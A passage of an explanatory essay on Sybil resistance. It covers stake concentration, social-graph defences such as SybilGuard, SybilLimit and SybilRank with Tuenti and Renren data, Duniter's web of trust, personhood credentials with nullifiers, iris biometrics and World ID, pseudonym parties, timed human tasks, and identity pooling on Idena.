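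Even when votes are proportional to tokens, other rights can reward splitting tokens across accounts. Maleki and colleagues describe a DAO that limits how many proposals each account can submit. If any wallet with 100 tokens can submit one proposal a week, a holder with 100,000 tokens can spread them over 1,000 wallets and submit 1,000 proposals a week without losing any votes. The DAO could instead allow one proposal a week for every 1,000 tokens, which would limit this holder to 100 a week but shut out people with fewer than 1,000 tokens. Requiring a deposit on each proposal would let small holders take part if they could afford it. Maleki and colleagues suggest tying submissions to physical devices that can't serve two accounts at once.

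### Is concentration a separate problem?

Security analyses of defences based on scarce resources usually test whether an attacker's share of the resource exceeds some threshold, such as a third. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki and colleagues argue that this test leaves out how the cost of influence grows the longer someone holds it.

Their result applies to any resource that an owner can divide, move between identities and reuse in the next period, as long as his total influence doesn't depend on how he divides it. Staked money meets these conditions, and so does mining hardware, though not the electricity it uses. Suppose each unit of influence requires an amount r of the resource. To hold s units for T periods, the owner acquires s × r once and keeps using it. Apart from coordination costs, which Maleki and colleagues assume grow slowly, the total doesn't depend on T, so the cost per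 unit per period falls towards zero as T grows. No change to the protocol's rules can prevent this while those conditions hold. If each identity instead needed something its owner had to supply again every period and couldn't share between identities, such as a person's live attention, the total would be at least s × T × r.

The usual reply is that concentration has nothing to do with Sybil resistance. A Sybil attacker gains by appearing to be many parties, while an owner with 22% of the stake would have the same weight under one name or many. The paper supports this by proving that dividing the resource among more identities leaves the owner's influence unchanged, as a split-proof rule should. The cost s × r is also proportional to influence, so twice the weight takes twice the ether. The paper describes owners as gaining disproportionate influence without proportional expenditure, but its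 proof shows a saving only over time.

Even that saving depends on ignoring the cost of locked capital. At the net rate of 2.37% a year used above, 300,000 validators with 32 ether each would cost their owner about 228,000 ether a year, and this cost grows with both s and T. Keeping influence is nearly free only for owners whose rewards cover what they could have earned elsewhere, including people who wanted to hold ether anyway.

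The paper's numerical comparison exaggerates the difference. Staking for those 300,000 validators takes 9.6 million ether, while the alternative would take 9.6 billion over about four and a half days, or 80 times all the ether in existence. But the second figure assumes that each validator uses up 32 ether every 6.4 minutes, whereas a staker gets the ether back.

However, the usual reply leaves out why many systems count identities. The user who stored her file on five nodes wanted five independent machines. Suppose her network picked nodes at random in proportion to stake, and its stake were divided like Ethereum's in January 2026. If each operator in the table counts as one party, at least two of her five copies would have about a 43% chance of ending up with the same operator. She would then have fewer independent copies than she thought, even though nobody had created a false identity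 to gain weight.

Requiring fresh effort in every period would not reveal who controls the nodes either. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system perfectly enforces the limits their alternative needs. Even if one did, a rich owner could buy a thousand devices and run a thousand nodes, though the continuing cost would be higher than with stake.

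## Using the social graph to bound fake accounts

An attacker can buy computing power or stake, but he can't link to an honest user on a social network unless that user accepts. He can create 10,000 fake accounts and link them to one another as densely as he likes. If few honest users accept links from them, only a few links, which researchers call attack edges, will join the fake accounts to the rest of the network, however many he creates.

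This bottleneck can be exploited with a random walk, which starts at an honest user, moves to one of her friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. In a network with n honest users and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest user crosses an attack edge with probability at most g × l / n. With a million honest users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the probability is at most 2%, however many accounts the attacker creates.

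### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons helped to design in 2006, uses such walks to let members of a network test one another without a central authority. Each member sends out one long walk, and Ann accepts Bob if his walk meets hers. Two long walks among honest users nearly always meet. Each member forwards all walks that arrive over a given link through the same outgoing link, so all walks that cross a given attack edge follow the same path afterwards. These walks differ only in how many steps they have left, and an attacker can use each to register one account on that path. Ann therefore accepts fewer false accounts per attack edge than there are steps in a walk. In a simulated network of a million users, a walk had about 2,000 steps.

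*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) cut this to about ten by replacing the long walk with many short ones. Ann now accepts Bob if one of her walks ends on the same link as one of his, unless too many other accounts have already matched her on the same links. If honest users have a million links among them and each user makes 3,000 walks, two honest users will average about nine matches. To outnumber a million honest users, an attacker would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard but nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit.

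### SybilRank, step by step

The company that runs a social network can see every friendship on it, so it can use a simpler calculation. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes one called SybilRank. The company divides a fixed amount of "trust" equally among a few accounts that it has checked by hand, called seeds. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends and keeps only what they send it. After a few rounds, the company divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

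Their example has five honest accounts, A to E, and four false ones, F to I. The honest accounts are linked by A–B, A–C, A–E, B–D, C–D and C–E, and the false ones by F–G, F–I, G–H, G–I and H–I. The only attack edge is B–F. The seeds, C and D, start with 324 units each. In the first round, C sends 108 to each of its three friends and D sends 162 to each of its two. In the second round, B passes a third of its 162 units over the attack edge to F.

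| Account | Links | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | Trust per link after 4 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 0 | 108 | 162 | 144 | 48 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 162 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 324 | 162 | 144 | 131 | 44 |
| D | 2 | 324 | 108 | 108 | 93 | 47 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 108 | 90 | 92 | 46 |
| F (false) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 | 18 |
| G (false) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
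| H (false) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| I (false) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

After four rounds, every honest account has at least 30 units per link and no false account has more than 18. If the rounds continued, trust would keep flowing to the false accounts until every account had 27 units per link, and the ranking would be useless. The company therefore has to stop after trust has spread evenly among honest users but before much of it has crossed the attack edges. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts.

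Dividing by the number of links keeps popular accounts from ranking high just because they are popular. It also stops an attacker from raising the rank of fake accounts by linking them to one another. In simulations, SybilRank became more accurate as the fake accounts linked to one another more densely, whereas EigenTrust, an older method that also passes trust along links, became less accurate.

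### The guarantee and its assumptions

SybilRank's guarantee has the same form as SybilLimit's. In a network of n accounts with g attack edges, the number of false accounts that rank above honest ones is at most a constant times g × log n. If ten false accounts are accepted per attack edge, as in SybilLimit, an attacker with 1,000 honest friends gets about 10,000 accounts accepted, whether he created 20,000 or 20 million.

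The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, honest users must be so well connected that a short walk from one of them can end up almost anywhere among the others, a property called fast mixing. Second, there must be few attack edges. SybilRank's proof also assumes that the attacker's links go to random honest users rather than to people near the seeds.

### Honest users in separate communities

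Early evidence supported the first assumption. Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were long enough to mix well in data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from a database of scientific co-authors.

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) were more sceptical in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*. They ran four schemes, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, on a simulated network of two 256-member communities with few links between them. All four schemes ranked the trusted member's community above the other, although their rankings within each community differed. In effect, the schemes were finding the community around the trusted member. A standard algorithm for finding communities, not designed for security, detected false accounts about as well.

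Schemes that use the social graph can mistake an isolated group of honest people for an attacker's accounts. Viswanath and colleagues used 40 links to attach 256 false accounts to a network of 512 honest users, then gradually rewired the honest users into two separate communities. The chance that a scheme ranked a random honest user above a random false one fell close to 50%, the level expected from random guessing. On eight real networks with simulated attackers, accuracy also tended to fall as communities became more distinct, with a correlation of −0.81.

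Attackers did even better when they could choose which users to befriend. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the schemes ranked false accounts above honest ones when the false accounts had links close to the trusted user.

SybilRank deals with separate communities by placing seeds in each one. This improved its accuracy in simulations, but somebody has to find the communities and check the seeds. Links close to a seed still reduced its accuracy, though less than they did for the other schemes.

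### The test on Tuenti

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, employed 14 people to check accounts that users had reported. Only about 5% of the accounts they checked were false. Cao and colleagues, one of whom worked at Tuenti, ran SybilRank on a snapshot from August 2011 with 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They checked about 100 accounts by hand to find seeds in the large communities. They then inspected 100 random accounts from every 50,000, starting from the bottom of the ranking.

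Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Tuenti's staff could check those 200,000 in about 570 hours and find some 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

Above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, the share of false accounts fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to false accounts that had made many real friends. The assumption that attack edges are few therefore held for accounts made in bulk, but not for those that had taken more work. It isn't clear how many of these more laborious accounts there were, because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of false accounts confidential.

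Cao and colleagues also tested whether honest users were well connected. Walks from ordinary users mostly needed fewer than 100 steps to mix, while walks from false accounts needed many more. This supports the first assumption, although 100 steps is far more than the 10 to 20 in the earlier data. It provides little evidence about the second assumption, because the false accounts compared were ones that SybilRank had already caught.

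Two features of the test probably helped SybilRank. Tuenti admitted new members only by invitation, so every fake account began with a link to whoever had invited it. Cao and colleagues also removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, some of which were fake, and set aside very new users, whose few friendships would have made them look suspicious.

### Fake accounts with real friends on Renren

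Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users, was much less favorable to these methods. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014), Yang, Wilson and colleagues extended their 2011 study and examined about 668,000 false accounts that Renren had identified. At least 70% of them had no link to any other false account. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to honest users, or about 155 per account. Most of the links within the group seem to have been accidental. Attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend, and some of those it found were other false accounts.

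The Renren data contradict the second assumption. At ten accounts per attack edge, 9.8 million attack edges would let in 98 million false accounts, over 1,500 times as many as the group contained. The false accounts seldom linked to one another, but this matters less because the guarantee limits only their links to honest users. In a random walk, a lone false account with 155 real friends resembles a popular member.

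Fake accounts on Renren could make friends easily. In a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, users accepted 26% of the accounts' friend requests on average, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. At a 26% acceptance rate, a fake account needs about 600 requests to make 155 friends. Renren required a CAPTCHA only from accounts that sent 50 or more requests in a day, so an attacker could send 600 in about two weeks without solving one.

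*SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) estimates how many friend requests honest users must accept before an attacker's false accounts can hide. It starts with the Facebook friendships of 63,392 people in New Orleans, adds a false copy of the network, and simulates as many requests between the two halves as there were friendships in the original. It then estimates conductance, which is low if a large group has few links to everyone else. When honest users accepted 1% of the requests, conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, so the false half stood out. At 10%, conductance was back at 0.020 and the false half no longer stood out, with only about 1.3 attack edges (links between honest and false accounts) per false account.

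Alvisi and colleagues conclude that these methods should no longer be used to judge every account in a network. They recommend that each user instead draw up a list of trustworthy accounts in her own part of the network.

A service can also leave false accounts in place and limit what they can do. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. SumUp, a voting scheme, counts every vote from a trusted neighborhood but accepts at most one vote over each link that leads out of it. An attacker outside the neighborhood with ten such links gets at most ten votes, but if one of his accounts gets inside, he can cast many more.

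Refused friend requests also help identify fake accounts, but a friendship graph doesn't record them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that flags an account if it sends many requests, fewer than half are accepted, and its friends are rarely friends with one another. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, it caught 98.7% of the fake ones and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones. Renren used a version of it to ban nearly 100,000 accounts in about six months. At Facebook, *Friend or Faux* (2020) also used people's responses to friend requests, and could detect new fake accounts that had sent only a few requests.

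*Integro* keeps the random walk but gives less weight to the links of people who seem likely to befriend fake accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti.

### Members who vouch for each other

In some systems, members explicitly vouch for one another. Duniter, software for running community currencies, uses this approach because every member receives a basic income in newly created money, so an attacker would collect another income for each false member. In the Ğ1, the first of these currencies, a newcomer needs certifications from five members, and each member can give at most 100. A distance rule also requires every member to be within five steps of at least 80% of the well-connected members.

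As in Douceur's model of vouching, five attackers can certify false members, who can then certify more. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) calculates the growth under the most efficient attack, in which the false members form layers. Each false member needs five certifications, but only one has to come from the previous layer, because the other four can come from its own. Each then gives four certifications to its own layer and has 96 left for the next, so each layer can be about 96 times as large as the last. The distance rule stops the growth after five layers, by which point a single unused certification could have produced about 86 million false members.

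Isenmann puts the upper bound at about 20 billion false members, in a network that had 2,590 members in April 2020. Attackers could get near that number only if every well-connected member had certified all of the attackers. This is unrealistic because members are supposed to certify only people they know. Attackers farther from the well-connected members also run into the distance rule sooner.

Isenmann also tried a simpler attack on the real network with 100,000 random groups of five members. Most groups could create about 100 false members, the most that five people can certify by themselves. A few could create around 1,500, which would be more than a third of the enlarged membership. This attack wastes many certifications, so a better strategy might create more false members.

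The analysis leaves out two of Duniter's rules. Members have to wait five days between certifications, so five attackers would need about 500 days to certify 100 false members, which gives honest members time to notice. But Duniter also removes anyone who no longer satisfies the distance rule, and attackers might be able to expel honest members by adding many well-connected false ones.

### When software can make friends

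A limit on false accounts per attack edge gives less protection the cheaper attack edges are to create. Suppose it takes ten hours of messaging to win a stranger's trust and create an attack edge, and each edge lets in ten false accounts. An attacker who pays people $5 an hour to write the messages spends $50 per edge, or $5 per account. If software could hold the same conversations for ten cents an hour, the cost would fall to ten cents per account, about the price of a phone verification in Britain. The software could also talk to thousands of people at once.

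We can't tell from the Renren and Tuenti results how much easier it has become to create attack edges, because most of the fake accounts there were spammers that needed little more than a click from each new friend. Attack edges were already easy to create where a click was enough, so better conversation would not change much there.

Conversational software is a bigger threat to some of the proposed repairs. Cao and colleagues suggested running SybilRank only on strong relationships, such as between people who list each other as close contacts. Viswanath and colleagues suggested using activity, such as messages, to exclude weak links. Either measure would stop a script that sends friend requests and then advertisements, but might not stop software that keeps up a friendly correspondence for months. Detectors that rely on refused friend requests would also become less effective if people accepted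 the software's requests as often as anyone else's.

Duniter's licence allows members to certify only people they know well enough. A member who has chatted with a friend online every day for a year may sincerely believe they know that friend well enough. Requiring members to meet in person before certifying one another would prevent people from using software to get certified through conversation alone, but it would also exclude honest people who live far from any member.

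## Credentials that allow one account per person

To address whitewashing, Friedman and Resnick proposed an intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym per community without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. A personhood credential extends this idea to many services across the internet. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled with it before, then gives her a digital credential.

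*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. The issuer must aim to give each person only one credential, with some protection against theft and transfer, such as an expiry date. The holder must also be able to use a separate pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can link their activities, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. A service can limit each person to one account by demanding a passport scan, but it then learns who they are. A CAPTCHA reveals nothing about the user, but it doesn't stop one person from opening many accounts.

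### From enrolment to use

Suppose Ann wants a credential. Her phone generates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and adds her public key to a list. If the issuer uses her passport for this check, it records the passport number but not which key she added.

When Ann joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that she holds the secret for some key on the list without revealing which one. On its own, the proof would let her open a hundred accounts, because each proof could have come from anyone on the list. Her phone therefore also sends a code called a nullifier, which it can calculate as

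nullifier = hash(secret, service name).

The proof also shows that the phone used the right secret. The forum stores the nullifier, and if Ann tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same nullifier and the forum refuses. An online shop has a different name, so her phone produces an unrelated nullifier there, and the forum and the shop can't match their records. If the forum bans Ann, it keeps her nullifier, and she can't open another account as long as she has the same secret.

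The formula has to use the secret key. If it used the public key, anyone with the issuer's list could calculate the code for every key and see which one was Ann's.

A service can also allow each person three accounts by including a number from 1 to 3 in the formula. Ann's three accounts will then have unrelated codes. Including the date instead gives her a daily quota without linking one day's activity to the next.

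Nullifiers hide only the credential, so websites can still recognise Ann by her browser settings or email address. An issuer could also identify her key by comparing when she enrolled with when the key appeared on the list.

### Checking for an earlier enrolment

The cryptography can't tell the issuer whether Ann has already enrolled under another name. The table compares four ways to find out.

| Method | Cost to an honest user | People it leaves out | Whom users must trust |
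|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Minutes, for someone who has one | About 850 million people with no official ID | The state behind the document |
| Iris scan | A trip to a scanner | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | The scanner's maker and the database's operators |
| Simultaneous meeting | A few hours, repeated | People who can't travel or are busy at that hour | The organisers at every site |
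| Timed tasks | Seconds, repeated | People with some disabilities, or offline at the time | Whoever sets and marks the tasks |

An issuer can also rely on vouching, but Adler and colleagues warn that a person may get separate social circles to vouch for them under different names.

Identity documents are the easiest place to start because the state has already done most of the checking. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, so a credential issuer doesn't have to rely on a photograph, which AI can fake. Organizations other than governments, such as charities, could issue credentials to people with passports.

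WorldDAO, which hosts a copy of the white paper for World ID, an iris-based system, argues against relying on documents because it is hard to tell whether a passport and a driving licence belong to the same person, and because people get new document numbers over time. These problems are serious for a global system that accepts every kind of document, but less so for an issuer that accepts one kind from one country. If that issuer stored only passport numbers, Ann could still enrol again whenever she renewed her passport. If it compared names and birth dates instead, it would refuse some people who shared both with someone already enrolled.

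Some governments are building digital wallets that offer similar proofs. Adler and colleagues mention the European Union's wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential as related projects. A wallet can protect its holder's privacy by proving she is over 18 without giving her name, but she could use the same proof to open a hundred accounts. To limit her to one, the wallet would also need something like a nullifier. Estonia's identity card, by contrast, lets people sign contracts and isn't designed to hide who signed.

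### How many people a biometric system can tell apart

A biometric issuer compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If there are N people in the database and two strangers match by mistake with probability p, the newcomer is wrongly refused with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is about N·p when that number is small.

Faces are not distinctive enough to ensure that each person has only one account. Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* takes one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good standard for face recognition. At that rate, with 100 people enrolled, almost 10% of newcomers would match a stranger. With a million enrolled, each newcomer would match about 1,000 people. Even if the false match rate were one in a million, each newcomer to a database of 16 million would match an average of 16 strangers. About 1% of people also have an identical twin,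 and face-recognition algorithms can't tell twins apart.

Irises vary much more. Software turns the pattern of an iris into a string of bits, and the codes of two different eyes differ in about half of them. The bits are partly correlated, so Daugman's 2,048-bit code has only about as much randomness as 245 independent coin tosses. That is still enough that the codes of two different eyes will almost never differ in fewer than 30% of their bits. A system can therefore accept a blurred image of the same eye even if up to 30% of the bits in its code are wrong.

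The next table uses false-match rates that Daugman reports from two trials by the US standards institute. The larger trial involved 1.2 trillion comparisons. The last two columns apply the formula above to a system that scans one eye.

| Disagreement allowed | Measured false-match rate | Newcomers refused, 16 million enrolled | Newcomers refused, 1 billion enrolled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 1 in 3.4 million | 99% | almost 100% |
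| 31% | 1 in 165 million | 9% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 1 in 2 billion | 0.8% | 39% |
| 28% | 1 in 40 billion | 0.04% | 2.5% |

Even a low rate of refusal can affect many people. India compared each new applicant for its Aadhaar identity number with everyone already enrolled, and 1.4 billion people make about 980 quadrillion pairs. At one false match in 40 billion, that would be about 24.5 million false matches. In theory, using both eyes solves this problem. Daugman calculates that if both must match with no more than 29% disagreement, the rate falls to about one in 10²⁰, which would leave about a 1% chance of any false match in the whole of India.

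False matches would be more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Daugman reports that the randomness of iris codes ranges from about 225 to 265 bits across ethnic groups, with 228 in a West African database. His estimates of how many people a one-eye system can enrol imply that false matches would be about 58 times as common at the bottom of that range as at the top.

A system can also fail to recognise someone who has already enrolled and give them a second credential. NIST, the same standards institute, tested one algorithm in 2026 on a database of 500,000 people. When the algorithm used both eyes and wrongly matched one newcomer in 1,000, it missed 0.61% of the people it should have recognised. At that rate, someone seeking a second credential would succeed about once in 164 attempts, and perhaps more often if they deliberately spoiled the image.

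If the algorithm wrongly refuses one newcomer in 1,000 when 500,000 people are enrolled, then p, the chance of a false match in each comparison, is about one in 500 million. At the same setting with 16 million people enrolled, it would wrongly refuse about 3% of newcomers, so the operator has to make matching stricter as the database grows. Daugman says this has little downside, because the false-match rate can fall 10,000-fold while the number of missed matches less than doubles. NIST's results for two eyes fit his claim, since a tenfold cut in false matches raised missed matches only from 0.51% to 0.61%. With one eye, the same cut raised them from 1.2% to 11.3%.

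### World ID

World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. To enrol, a person looks into a device called the Orb, which photographs her eyes and converts the images to iris codes. According to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), each code has 12,800 bits, and the system tries 31 slightly rotated versions in case she tilted her head. Each rotation gives a stranger's code another chance to match, so p can be up to 31 times the rate for a single comparison. World's codes also differ from Daugman's, so the table above does not measure World's accuracy.

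Tools for Humanity originally ran the comparison on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. World ID now splits each code into pieces and stores them on separate computers, which jointly check whether two codes match. *BioBind* (2026) notes that the published method assumes that all the operators follow the protocol and that most of them don't collude. It adds that such methods do not by themselves ensure that the code they check, the code they store and the new credential all come from the same scan. A hacked Orb might therefore be able to enrol people who don't exist.

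World is far from its original target of a billion sign-ups by 2023, which MIT Technology Review reported in 2022. A sponsored article on BeInCrypto, published some time after April 2025, claimed more than 16 million verified people and 1,500 Orbs in 23 countries. In *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*, midian182 put enrolment at about 2% of the goal, or about 20 million people. If each Orb enrolled 100 people a day, 1,500 Orbs would take about 18 years to enrol the other 980 million.

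Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data and obtains consent. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data for up to three months, after complaints that it had scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop scanning that May, because it collected more data than it needed and kept it too long. In January 2025 Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for scans, saying payment could undermine free consent. Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' data in May 2025, partly because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to enrol. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have lifted their restrictions.

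World answered its critics in a white paper in March 2026, arguing that a private proof of personhood reduces surveillance because services that can't recognise people have to monitor them more closely. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* replied that the company promises to give individuals control while trying to build a single system for the whole world. The article contrasts this with the view of Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity and thinks the foundation should be public, with rules about who may issue and revoke credentials. World's argument is sound if the alternative is a passport scan at every website, but it doesn't show that World should be the issuer.

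### Meeting at the same time

In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed issuing credentials at "pseudonym parties", which require no names, documents or biometrics. Organisers in every city would close the doors at the same time, for example noon, and hand one credential to each person as they leave. Nobody can be at two parties at once, so each person gets only one credential.

This method comes close to meeting Douceur's requirement that participants have nearly equal resources and take the test at the same time. Each person has only one body, so participants are much more equal in this test than in one based on computing power, which varies enormously between computers.

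The credentials must expire, or someone could collect a new one at each party and keep them all. If members had to attend a two-hour party every three months, each would spend eight hours a year proving that they were one person. People who work at that time or care for someone at home may not be able to go. A dishonest organiser is a bigger danger, because he could report 200 people when only 50 came and give away the extra 150 credentials. Organisers in other cities could not easily check his count.

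Encointer, a community currency project, reduces the organisers' power by assigning people to small groups at random locations, where they confirm one another's presence. If colluders hold a tenth of the spots, a random group of ten has about a one in 7,000 chance of a colluding majority. But everyone has to meet strangers at a location they did not choose.

### Timed human tasks

In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose repeated tests that people can take at home. An account stays active only if someone passes a short test for it by the deadline in each period. If one person can pass at most τ tests per period, an attacker who employs m people can keep at most m·τ accounts active.

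They tried four kinds of test on 30 people aged 18 to 45 and on several AI models.

| Task | People who passed | Average time | AI models that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Match a distorted image | 92% | 6 seconds | 12% |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 12 seconds | 18% |
| Read a random phrase aloud or make a movement | 100% | 8 seconds | about 0% |
| Follow or select moving targets | 95% | 15 seconds | about 0% |

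The tests make it harder for an attacker to avoid human work, but they do not by themselves limit each person to one account. Someone who matches an image in 6.2 seconds and passes 92% of the time could keep about 530 accounts active if each needed only one test an hour. At a wage of $5 an hour, each account would cost less than a cent an hour. If all accounts had to answer within the same 15 seconds, the same person could manage only about two, but honest users would also have to be at their screens at that moment. Without retries, a person who passes each test 92% of the time would have only a 37% chance of passing twelve monthly tests in a row.

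The gap between people and software is also weaker evidence than it looks. Maleki and colleagues used general-purpose models through their ordinary interfaces, without adapting them to the tasks, and slow replies caused many of the failures. An attacker would write a program for these tasks. Software that reads phrases aloud is already common, so the zero for that task probably reflects the set-up more than what software can do. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest changing the tasks as AI improves. A service would then have to keep finding tasks that AI can't do but that older people and people with poor sight or hearing can.

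### The case for credentials

Adler and colleagues argue that AI weakens most other ways of recognising people, because it can pass both CAPTCHAs and video checks. But AI systems can't appear in person or break modern cryptography. A credential that requires an in-person visit and is secured by cryptography is therefore hard for them to fake and hard for an attacker to collect in bulk. Adler and his co-author Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, but their paper does not endorse any issuer.

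A credential would also let a service deter second accounts without charging everyone for their first. With nullifiers, a person's first account can be free, while a second is impossible or at least costs as much as buying someone else's credential. The service could then use a flat vote, a cap or a square-root rule without rewarding people who split their holdings among accounts. Free trials and sign-up credits would also be safer, and bans would be harder to escape.

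Credentials would limit a deceptive holder to one account instead of thousands. She could still lie or let an AI agent run her account, and Adler and colleagues don't claim that credentials would end deception.

### Objections and replies

Douceur said that large networks need a central authority, and an issuer is one. Nullifiers limit what the issuer can learn but don't stop it from cheating. If it secretly added 5,000 keys of its own to the list, it could cast a third of the votes in a poll with 10,000 honest voters. The privacy that protects Ann would also prevent anyone from tracing those votes to the issuer's keys. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of people enrolled, but the issuer might have falsified both. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and perhaps a consortium like ICANN, so that no single organisation has full control.

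They also want several issuers to compete, so that people who distrust one can choose another. In *Verifying Humanness*, a study of what users want from personhood credentials, some participants preferred a government issuer for public services but a private company with oversight for social media.

If a service accepts three issuers, one person can open three accounts. That is much better than 3,000, but it still distorts a vote. If a tenth of the members get all three credentials and the rest get one, that tenth has a quarter of the votes. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer. Both suggestions reduce the choice that several issuers were supposed to provide.

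Lost keys create another conflict with privacy. If Ann loses her phone, an issuer that never recorded which key was hers can't cancel the old credential. If it gives her a new one, she can claim to lose her phone every month and collect twelve credentials a year. If it refuses, she has to wait until the old one expires, which takes six months on average if credentials last a year. Monthly expiry would cut the average wait to two weeks, but everyone would have to renew twelve times a year. A backup code would let Ann recover her old secret without revealing who she is, if she still has the code.

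Each new secret also gives its holder new nullifiers, so a service can no longer recognise someone it has banned. Issuers can avoid this by having people keep the same secret when they renew, but a person whose secret has been stolen needs a new one.

A thief may be unable to renew a stolen credential if renewal requires the owner's passport or a scan of the owner's eyes. Coercion is harder to deal with, because an abusive partner or an employer can force the owner to renew it. A government can also refuse credentials to its critics, which would shut them out of any service that requires one. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional for basic services, but the limit of one account per person would then not restrict people who choose not to prove their personhood.

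## When real people rent, sell or pool their identities

A credential can show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, but it can't show who controls it. In a system with one vote per person, an organiser who pays 500 people to enrol and then runs their accounts himself has 500 votes, even though every account passed an honest check. Companies had the same problem when large shareholders put shares in nominees' names and directed their votes.

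Credentials still make an attacker's work harder. Adler and colleagues note that manipulators have long paid people in low-wage countries to run many false personas each, whereas with credentials an attacker needs a new person for every account. *Clear Human Web* (2026) points out that the protection this gives depends on what an identity costs and who will sell one. The history of a network called Idena shows that people may sell their identities for little money.

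### Idena's simultaneous tests

Idena is a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and tried to give each person one vote and one share of its newly created tokens. Every one to three weeks, all participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles at the same time, each a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. A few people could probably manage two accounts, or very rarely three, but nobody could manage a hundred. Software that could pass the test would have been a bigger threat, but bots failed to create accounts during the period studied, up to May 2022.

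Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a deposit, and anyone with the account's key could close the account and withdraw the deposit. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the deposit after the sale and leave the buyer with a closed account.

Early opinions of Idena differed. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of such systems, counted 4,012 validated identities and concluded that Idena "successfully provides a proof of personhood". Bryan Ford, who had proposed pseudonym parties, warned in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that an attacker could hire people through online job platforms to take the tests under central direction.

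*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how organisers soon did roughly what Ford had feared. Groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same time. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people who would take the tests, or find others to take them, for payment in local currency. Altered versions of Idena's software let people take the test without seeing their account's key, which the organiser kept. Each account ran on its own server with its own internet address, so the accounts looked independent.

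Idena's community expected that banning known pools would only drive them into hiding, so in March 2021 it let accounts join pools openly. Members no longer needed to give the organiser their keys. A pool needed only one server, and its organiser received the members' spendable rewards, but the whole pool had only one vote.

The change made pools visible and much cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, while the share held by people on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

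### How much the organisers controlled

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the organiser held the members' keys, such as many accounts joining or closing within moments of one another, or handing over everything they had earned before they joined. All 31 pools showed signs of this kind. They then counted pools that had sent money to each other as one entity, which left 23 entities.

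| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three largest entities | 19% | 24% |
| All 23 entities | 40% | 48% |
| People on their own | 27% | 18% |

The 23 entities exclude 84 medium-sized pools, which held another 21.5% of accounts, so the true extent of pooling was greater. This method would also miss an organiser who kept his accounts out of any declared pool.

The evidence for central control is strong, but the evidence that participants didn't understand the arrangement is weaker. Ohlhaver and colleagues call most of them "puppets", but concede that willing members who handed over their keys would leave the same transaction records. They infer ignorance partly from finding no advertisements for key-keeping services and no complaints from members about unpaid money. Organisers in Russia and Indonesia, who ran about 14% of all accounts, said openly that they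 paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian organiser shared a video of children taking part, though it isn't clear whether anyone paid them. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its tokens, but that gave them little reason to exaggerate its failure.

### The trade in World IDs

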